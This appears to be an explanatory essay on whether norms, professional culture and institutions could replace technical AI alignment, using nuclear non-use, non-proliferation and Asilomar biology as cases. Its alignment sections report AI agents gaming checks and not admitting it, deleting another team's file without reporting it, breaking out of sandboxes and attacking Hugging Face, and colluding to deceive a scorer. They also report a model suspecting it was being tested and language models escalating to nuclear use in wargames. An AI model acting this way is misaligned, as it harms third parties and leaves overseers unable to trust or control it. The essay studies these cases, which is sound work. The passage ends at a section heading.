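# Can changes in norms, professional culture and institutions replace technical AI alignment?

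## What it would mean for norms to replace technical alignment

Technical alignment covers methods for making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and methods for checking that it does. Some people who worry about advanced AI put their main hope in changing what people value, what professions permit and what institutions enforce, so that nobody builds the most dangerous systems, or so that those who do build them take care. The history of other technologies gives this hope some support. For example, no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and this restraint did not come from making the weapons harmless. Whether the same could happen with AI depends partly on what "replace" means.

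### What alignment researchers are trying to do

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and the system is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting behaviour fits the score but may not fit what the developers intended, and much alignment research is about that gap.

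A common failure of this kind is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small case in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) was asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

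Checking is the other half of the job, and it's harder than it sounds. Testers usually look for reward hacking by reading through what the agent did, or by having another language model judge it, and Efroni points out that both can be unreliable. Efroni's own method plants detectable loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can register automatically when an agent uses one. (This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes. Agents may still find others.)

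Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines alignment more broadly, as the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The narrower definition has the advantage of separating the problem of getting a system to do what someone intends from the problem of getting people to intend decent things. An AI that faithfully helps a murderer is aligned in the narrow sense. Norms plainly affect what people intend, but it's much less obvious that they could remove the need to solve the first problem.

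### Norms, taboos, professional cultures, institutions

A norm is a shared expectation about what one ought to do, which people uphold by approving and disapproving. In many places no law makes people queue for a bus, but others glare at anyone who pushes in, and that is usually enough to deter it. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the advantage, as when a family short of money doesn't think of eating its dog to save on food.

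Professional culture means the habits and standards that members of an occupation teach and enforce among themselves. A good electrician tests that a wire is dead before touching it, even when a colleague says the power is off, and corrects an apprentice who skips the test. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules, such as a regulator, a treaty or a review board, that gives a norm procedures and penalties. For example, nearly everyone thinks restaurant kitchens should be clean, and food inspectors enforce that norm by visiting kitchens and giving them written scores, and they can close them.

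What a norm requires matters as much as how strong it is. An abstention norm forbids building or using a thing at all, as when a household won't have a gun in the house. A care norm allows the thing but requires precautions, such as keeping the gun in a locked cabinet. For AI, an abstention norm might forbid training any system above a certain level of capability, while a care norm might forbid releasing such a system before outsiders have tested it. People who talk about "changing the culture" around AI often mean both, but the two relate to alignment research in nearly opposite ways.

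### The risk as a product of three factors

The risk from misaligned AI breaks down like this:

> P(someone builds dangerous AI) × P(it is misaligned, if someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it and it is misaligned)

A "dangerous" system is one that could cause a catastrophe if it pursued goals nobody intended, and a "misaligned" system does pursue such goals. The formula leaves out the further risk of people deliberately misusing AI.

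An abstention norm lowers the first factor. Technical alignment lowers the second, and so does a care norm, by getting more developers to take precautions. Institutional checks lower the third. These are the laws, liability, audits and roles that limit the harm an imperfect AI system can do once it is in use.

Developers already reason in roughly these terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It argues separately that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These claims address the second and third factors, and Anthropic is more confident about the second.

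Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that someone builds dangerous AI, a 30% chance that it is misaligned, and a 40% chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

| Situation | Someone builds it | Misaligned | Catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.108 |
| Alignment research halves the second factor | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.054 |
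| An abstention norm halves the first | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.054 |
| A nearly unbroken abstention norm | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0012 |
| Only the careful developers abstain | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.108 |

Halving any factor halves the risk, so on this arithmetic a norm that works half the time reduces the risk as much as research that works half the time. This is a point in favour of norms, and technical researchers sometimes overlook it.

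The last row of the table, however, shows how an abstention norm could fail to reduce risk. Conscientious developers are the most likely to follow such a norm. If they drop out and reckless ones continue, a system is less likely to be built, but any system that is built is more likely to be misaligned, and the two changes can cancel out. The size of this effect depends on which developers remain, which can't be calculated from a formula.

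Experts also disagree about the inputs. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, and three of the objections they were asked about correspond closely to the three factors. 42% agreed that AGI (for Field, AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. The answers also date from January 2025 at the latest, and those about the distance to AGI are probably the most outdated, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in black hole physics.

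For the extremes, Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Because the three factors in this formula are probabilities, their product can't be larger than the smallest of them. Anyone who gets 99% from the formula must therefore put all three factors at 99% or more, while a sceptic needs only one factor near zero.

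### Substitutes and complements

A substitute reduces the need for another thing, and a full substitute removes that need. A lifeguard is a partial substitute for knowing how to swim, while draining the pool is a full one. A complement makes another thing more valuable. For example, a rule that every child must pass a swimming test makes good swimming teachers more valuable, but it achieves very little in a town that has none.

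An abstention norm is a substitute for technical alignment in the sense that a stronger norm reduces the benefit of alignment research. At the starting point above, research that halves the second factor removes 0.054 of risk. Once a norm has halved the first factor, the same research removes 0.027, which is still a strong reason to do it. The benefit shrinks to 0.0006, a ninetieth of its original size, only with the nearly unbroken norm.

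How close to zero the first factor must be depends on how much risk people will accept. If they will accept a risk of one in a thousand, and the other two factors are 0.3 and 0.4, the chance that anyone builds dangerous AI must stay below about 0.8%. That limit covers the whole period in which somebody could build it, so small yearly chances of a breach (an act that breaks the norm, openly or in secret) add up against it.

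A care norm, by contrast, makes alignment research more valuable but can't replace research that nobody has done. Suppose researchers have a method that cuts the chance of misalignment from 0.3 to 0.15, and whoever builds the dangerous system has a one in five chance of using it. The second factor, the chance of misalignment, is then 0.27. If a care norm raises the chance of use to nine in ten, the second factor drops to 0.165 and the total risk falls from about 0.097 to about 0.059. But if the method does nothing, the second factor stays at 0.3 however many developers use it.

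Institutional checks fall somewhere in between. They would fully replace technical alignment if they could make a misaligned system harmless. Some, such as a liability rule that makes companies slower to hand over control of a power grid, require no insight into the system. But an auditor who has to certify that a system is safe needs the checking half of technical alignment to tell whether it is.

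### How far technical alignment had got by late 2026

Some of the measurements are encouraging. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and by December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models, each tested in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, which looks like progress, although the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

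Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). However, Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

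Other evidence from 2026 is worse. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Faisal recounts that, in the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, citing recent disclosures about model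 behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

None of these percentages is the second factor in the formula. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will mostly cheat over minor things, while a system with a dangerous goal might behave perfectly until it had a real opportunity. Rates for single agents may also be a poor guide to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models, the most capable general systems of the time. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

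An abstention norm is needed only if the second factor is not already close to zero, and a care norm is useful only if some method can change that factor. The evidence suggests that both conditions hold, so both kinds of norm could matter.

### What to ask of each case

Past norms against dangerous technologies and practices are the best evidence of how much a norm can do, as long as we ask the same questions about each.

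One consideration is how long the norm took to form. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November, so a norm that needs thirty years to settle would have to govern systems very unlike the ones that prompted it. Another is how many people or organisations had to comply. A handful of governments can watch one another, but it is much harder to watch everyone who can download a model. Gray Swan's list includes four models with open weights, which anybody with enough hardware can run and modify.

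It also matters how breaches of a norm come to light and how much harm a single breach does. In the July incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part in it. A breach might have stayed hidden for longer if no victim had been in a position to notice. When each breach harms only a few people, the resulting scandal can lead people to strengthen the norm, but they have no chance to do so if the first serious breach is the catastrophe.

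The last question is what besides conviction led people to follow the norm. Fear of retaliation, the threat of lawsuits, high costs or little use for what the norm forbade may explain much of the compliance that admirers tend to credit to conscience. Where they do, the norm is a model for AI only if similar conditions hold for AI.

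## The norm against using nuclear weapons

People who hope that norms can hold back a dangerous technology usually cite nuclear weapons first. The norm prohibits only the use of these weapons, which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, defines as dropping or launching one outside a test. Governments can build nuclear weapons, aim them and threaten to fire them without breaking this norm, and they have done all three on a huge scale. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 of them aimed at each other, according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine *Asterisk*.

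Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after 1945, and that nobody can fully explain the record of non-use without it, though she doesn't claim that it explains most of that record. The article and her 2007 book of the same name test this on four wars: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf in 1991.

### How to tell a taboo from prudence

If prudence explains a president's decision against a nuclear strike, the records of the meetings should be about retaliation, escalation, the number of bombs available and whether they would destroy the target. Tannenwald looks for two other kinds of evidence, which would point to a taboo. Leaders may treat other people's revulsion as a reason against a strike, even if they don't share it, or they may say that a strike would simply be wrong, without weighing the consequences at all. If the taboo is very strong,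 nobody may even raise the option.

Officials' silence about using nuclear weapons is ambiguous evidence of a norm, though, because officials don't discuss useless options either. The best tests are wars in which nuclear weapons would have been useful, the enemy couldn't retaliate with its own, and someone involved in the decision wanted to use them. Tannenwald chose wars in which American leaders had no need to fear nuclear retaliation.

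In 1945 there was no taboo against using nuclear weapons. Most officials who knew about the bomb assumed the United States would use it as soon as it was ready, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the bombings.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Five years later the United States was fighting North Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons, and for a while it was losing. In November 1950 President Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were "under active consideration". The British prime minister hurried to Washington, and Third World officials complained that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans. A State Department official had already warned that an atomic strike would outrage the world even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning".

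The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had practical objections. They thought the stockpile was too small to use in Asia, that Korea offered few good targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But these objections may not have been purely practical. Tannenwald points out that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to see good targets, while those who didn't tended to see none. Truman's dislike of the bomb may also have slowed preparations for using it on a battlefield. If so, the norm helped create the practical obstacles that a sceptic would cite as evidence against its influence.

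Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, provides better evidence that the taboo existed, because he wanted it gone. His National Security Council discussed atomic weapons seven times that spring. The stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer an objection. Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" would have to go, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The meetings were secret, so they were probably describing a constraint they really felt. But the constraint was not absolute, and in 1953 it mostly delayed a decision to use the weapons. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with them if the peace talks collapsed, and a few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms for reasons of their own.

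The United States lost a long war in Vietnam to an enemy without nuclear weapons, and never used its own. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and railways might have killed fewer people than the war did. He recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with the restraint. Officials did worry that China would join the war, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1964 that he "could not imagine a case" for considering nuclear weapons. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

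In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the military research organisation RAND, described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion to hurl metal projectiles or conventional explosives at the enemy. In one design, the troops on the ground would feel only conventional effects. In another, the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners unanimously opposed every version. Worries about fallout, civilian deaths or poor results on the battlefield can't easily explain their opposition. Cohen came to believe that they objected to the act of setting off a nuclear explosive in war, wherever and however it was done.

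The norm restrained Richard Nixon, although he probably didn't share it. In 1969 his staff planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, and Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. The protesters opposed the war in general, so this is only weak evidence about nuclear weapons. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used small nuclear weapons secretly, as he bombed Cambodia. That is worrying for AI, because a company can hide the training of a model far more easily than a president can hide a nuclear explosion.

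By the 1991 Gulf War, senior officials were defending the norm themselves. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options against Iraq, General Colin Powell replied that "we're not going to let that genie loose". The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". President Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons even in response to a chemical attack, although his secretary of state deliberately left Iraq unsure of this. These are the clearest expressions of the taboo in the record, but the war was also its easiest test, because American commanders believed they could win without nuclear weapons.

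Tannenwald suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons also had a perverse effect in the Gulf War, because it drew attention away from other destructive methods and made them easier to accept. American forces used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to small nuclear weapons, and bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to a great many civilian deaths from disease and shortages. A norm that forbids a technology rather than a harm can lead people to cause the same harm in other ways. An AI norm that forbade only models above a certain size might have a similar effect.

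By 1953 the norm was a nuisance to presidents, by the mid-1960s many senior officials believed in it, and by 1991 the White House defended it. American public opinion changed before the government did, and by 1954 it had turned against first use of the bomb. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald gives part of the credit to a worldwide grassroots antinuclear movement, which could point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also helped that few people had to comply, since only a handful of governments had the weapons and in the United States the decision to use them rested with the president. Nobody has broken the norm since 1945, so nobody knows whether it would survive a breach.

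### Rival explanations

Most accounts of nuclear restraint start with deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation. Another explanation is that the weapons aren't very useful. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul attributes restraint to a tradition that is something between prudence and a taboo. He argues that leaders uphold it because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent, but that they can break it when the stakes are high enough.

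| Explanation | Why leaders hold back | When they should use the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | They fear nuclear retaliation | When the enemy has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector |
| Poor usefulness | Ordinary weapons do the job as well | When ordinary weapons are failing and good nuclear targets exist |
| Tradition | They fear for their reputation and dislike the precedent | When the stakes outweigh the damage |
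| Taboo | They think it wrong, or depend on people who do | Almost never, and they should resist even studying it |

Deterrence explains well why the superpowers didn't attack each other from the late 1950s on. It explains much less well why nuclear weapons weren't used in wars against countries that couldn't retaliate. Tannenwald adds two non-American examples of such wars, Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Limited military usefulness may explain why the weapons weren't used in the Gulf, but there were targets in Vietnam, and Cohen's designs should have attracted at least some interest.

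Paul's tradition is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Dulles and Nixon both fit it, since they worried about what others would think. Even Cohen's audience might fit, because an official who cared only about precedent would want a clear line, and "no nuclear explosions" is much clearer than "no large ones". But Tannenwald finds little sign in the Korean War records that officials worried about showing the world that nuclear weapons were usable. That concern became prominent only in the early 1960s, when the spread of the weapons became an issue. Looking back in 1997, McNamara insisted that world opinion played no part in their restraint and that "we thought it was wrong", but people tend to remember their motives as better than they were.

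The record is mixed. Some leaders held a moral conviction against using nuclear weapons, and others obeyed the norm because their allies and voters held that conviction. Either motive was enough to prevent a nuclear strike. However, concern for reputation is a less reliable restraint than conviction because it depends on other people finding out.

### What the public says in experiments

If using nuclear weapons is strictly taboo, ordinary people should reject a nuclear strike however well it would work. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by giving Americans an invented news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The experimenters varied how likely each attack was to succeed.

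When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 70%, the share roughly doubled, and at 45% it reached about half. More people still said they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear strike. The experimenters concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that military usefulness drives most of its judgement. (There was some aversion. With equal odds of success and equal deaths, four in five people preferred the conventional attack.)

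Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked about a nuclear strike with much graver moral consequences. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can press on toward Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Iran's second-largest city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill two million, about 48% still preferred it and about 60% said they would approve.

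Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks*. They found substantial support in all four countries for nuclear strikes that were expected to give a military advantage.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the scenarios in these surveys are fictitious and leave out real political stakes and context. Respondents don't have to face allies or see the destroyed city on the news. The invented news stories also leave out most of the politicians, generals and churches who would argue against a strike in a real crisis. Still, if 60% of people will approve of killing two million civilians in a questionnaire, it would be rash to rely on public revulsion to stop a president who is losing a war.

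### Leaders decide, but publics matter

The more fundamental reply is that members of the public don't launch nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), an article that criticises the survey research, describes crises in which policymakers actually had to decide whether to use them. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a plan for four phases of escalation, the last involving general nuclear war.

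There is less evidence on such people, but it is more reassuring. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) examined the records of 26 Cold War wargames played by American officials and strategists. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Like survey respondents, they faced no real consequences, so the artificial setting can't fully explain why the public seems so willing to use these weapons in surveys. The players may have learned caution from experience in government or from knowing what escalation looks like, and most people have had no occasion to learn it.

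This makes the norm depend partly on professional culture and also on who holds office. Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British opposition from 2015 to 2020, said that as prime minister he would never authorise a nuclear strike, whereas Eisenhower wanted to treat the bomb as just another weapon.

Public opinion still matters indirectly. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war on the Soviet Union, but that a much larger share of people abroad would doubt it was just. Similarly, in 1950 the protests that alarmed Truman's government came largely from other countries. In *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, Sukin and Seitz (2026) report a survey experiment in which public opinion in the threatening country affected whether others believed a nuclear threat, particularly when that country was a democracy. Public opposition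 can therefore weaken a threat even if the public has no say over the launch.

### Threats over Ukraine and Iran

Russia's leaders have made frequent nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. None of these threats breaks the norm as Tannenwald defines it, because it forbids only the use of nuclear weapons. They may still weaken the norm by making nuclear war seem like an ordinary topic. But Russia hasn't followed through, and Sukin and Seitz compare Vladimir Putin to the boy who cried wolf, whose warnings lost their force through repetition. The norm might explain Russia's restraint, but fear of a Western response, or doubt about what a nuclear strike would achieve, would also explain it.

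The 2026 war on Iran is closer to the cases Tannenwald studied, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. On 7 April, President Trump wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reached a deal and opened the Strait of Hormuz. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* that some people feared a nuclear strike and that the threat drew broad international criticism, including from Pope Leo XIV. Trump backed away from the threat and announced a ceasefire the same day.

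On 23 April a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon. Trump asked why he would, having "decimated" Iran by conventional means, then added that a nuclear weapon "should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Reuters, 2026). The first reply is an argument from usefulness, while the "never" is the kind of taboo talk that Tannenwald looks for. Public remarks are weaker evidence than secret minutes, but a president who had threatened a civilisation two weeks earlier repeated the norm rather than attacking it as Eisenhower did. By his account, the conventional campaign was also going well, so he had little military reason to break the norm.

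### Why only nine countries have the weapons

A norm against using nuclear weapons can be enough even when thousands exist, because someone has to order a launch. A misaligned AI system might do harm without anyone ordering it to, so a norm against building dangerous AI is better compared to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which has a more mixed record.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. McNamara had just given him a list of eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them built weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Today nine countries have the bomb, while about two dozen keep some ability to build one.

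Robichaud names several reasons why few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that did not have them, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected their declared facilities. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries tightened their controls on nuclear equipment and materials. Sanctions and force reinforced these measures, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks that another factor, the norm against acquiring the weapons, may matter more than any of these.

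Inspectors relied heavily on honest declarations, and in the 1990s they learned that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had all hidden nuclear work. A patient cheat could probably succeed, so the small number of cheats suggests that most governments didn't want the bomb very much. Tannenwald makes a related point about Sweden and Switzerland, which went without nuclear weapons even though they could have built them and had no American guarantee of protection. Regional treaties also helped neighbours reassure each other. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one that bans nuclear weapons from their territory.

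But a country may go without nuclear weapons for reasons other than a norm against them. Most countries have no enemy that would justify the expense, and some of those that do are protected by a powerful ally. South Korea is a useful test because it faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and relies on American protection. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) carries the headline that a majority of South Koreans want nuclear weapons, amid concerns about American defence. If the norm were the main reason South Korea has none, doubts about its ally shouldn't matter so much.

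The timing also suggests that the harder measures mattered more. Six years after the treaty opened for signature, the CIA still thought that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build the bomb. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it served more as a signal than as a barrier. The guarantees and export controls got much stronger only after India's test. A reasonable reading is that the norm and a lack of need kept most countries from trying, that alliances and controls stopped many of those who were tempted, and that no peaceful measure stopped the most determined. Pakistan, for example, got the bomb after Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get it.

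The controls could also target physical materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from specialised plants that inspectors can watch. Large clusters of computer chips may offer a similar target for controls on AI, but Robichaud notes that it's hard to tell whether people are using them for good or ill. Unlike plutonium, a trained model is also a file that people can copy.

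The great powers also needed a reason to cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the treaty with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

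At best, non-proliferation has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons to nine. It would have failed completely if the danger came from even one country building them.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

It would help a great deal if AI systems absorbed human taboos from their training text. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested whether they do by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

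At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Claude used these weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In their written reasoning, all three models described the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as special, but they mostly treated the decision to take it as a practical one.

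The models did treat all-out nuclear war differently. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser step, and a random "accident" built into the game pushed it to the top. (Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so some of the tactical strikes may not have been choices either.)

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, Nixon gave up Duck Hook while he was losing a war, and GPT-5.2's restraint failed in a similar position.

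These were games, and people may launch missiles in a game even if they are peaceful in real life. The countries were fictional, the rules rewarded winning, and some prompts told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and the companies have since released newer models that may behave differently. Still, two comparisons suggest that the artificial setting doesn't fully explain the results. The officials in Pauly's wargames were also playing a game, and they held back. Payne also cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

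Payne suggests that the models may lack the taboo because it depends on fear and horror, which they don't have. He also suggests that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because all the crises we can study since 1945 happen to have ended without nuclear use. The training text may also contribute, since it includes a lot of Cold War strategy that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The games can't show which explanation is right.

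These results do count against the idea that AI systems automatically adopt human norms. The models could describe the nuclear threshold well but crossed it anyway. Getting an AI system to keep a human taboo, even when it is losing and short of time, requires training it to do so and checking that the training worked, and both are technical alignment work.

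## Laboratory safety rules and the ban on biological weapons

A dangerous microbe can infect a technician, leave the building and spread without anyone intending it, so in this respect biology resembles AI more than nuclear weapons do. Biology is also a useful case because biologists and governments have tried both norms against doing certain work and norms for doing it carefully, sometimes for the same research.

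### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused disease or cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments the committee thought riskiest and called for an international meeting. The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

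About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match precautions to the estimated risk of each one. Riskier experiments would need a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it, and a few would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants.

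No breach of the 1974 pause ever came to light, but biologists had unusually good reasons to comply. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of the American ones depended on NIH money. The pause lasted seven months, so nobody lost much by waiting, especially since rivals were waiting too. Microbiologists already had sealed cabinets and filtered air for working with natural pathogens, so there was an obvious way to resume. The norm quickly changed from not doing the experiments to doing them carefully, which was possible only because these precautions already existed.

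Compliance was less perfect once the rules were permanent and the rewards were larger. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material, but the public learned of the episode only months later.

NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only minimal precautions. Tests and experience suggested that the risks were much smaller than people had feared, and a new industry was eager to use the technique. Asilomar is therefore a weaker precedent than its admirers suggest, because biologists never had to give up something valuable for long, and nobody found out what they would have done if the danger had been real.

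The institution has lasted much longer than the pause. In August 2026, 50 years after the first guidelines, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace them with a policy on all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. The draft would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money.

### Who chose the question

According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), one purpose of the meeting was to discuss how to deal with "the potential biohazards of this work". Microbiologists are well placed to judge whether a modified bacterium might escape and make people ill. The organisers deliberately left out three questions on which microbiologists have no special authority: whether anyone should alter human genes, who should own the results of the research, and what armies might do with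 them. The first of these became urgent in 2018 with the birth of gene-edited babies.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Later critics, including the historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, argued that the narrow agenda helped scientists keep control of their field. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none. The public was more involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and asked a board of ordinary residents to review them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which suggests scientists had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

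In the organisers' defence, a meeting that tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering in four days would probably have settled nothing. The norm formed so fast partly because the question was narrow. That narrowness is also a reason to be careful about letting AI developers write their own norms, since a conference of developers could produce excellent rules for testing new models without ever discussing whether to build them.

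### Containment levels and biosafety culture

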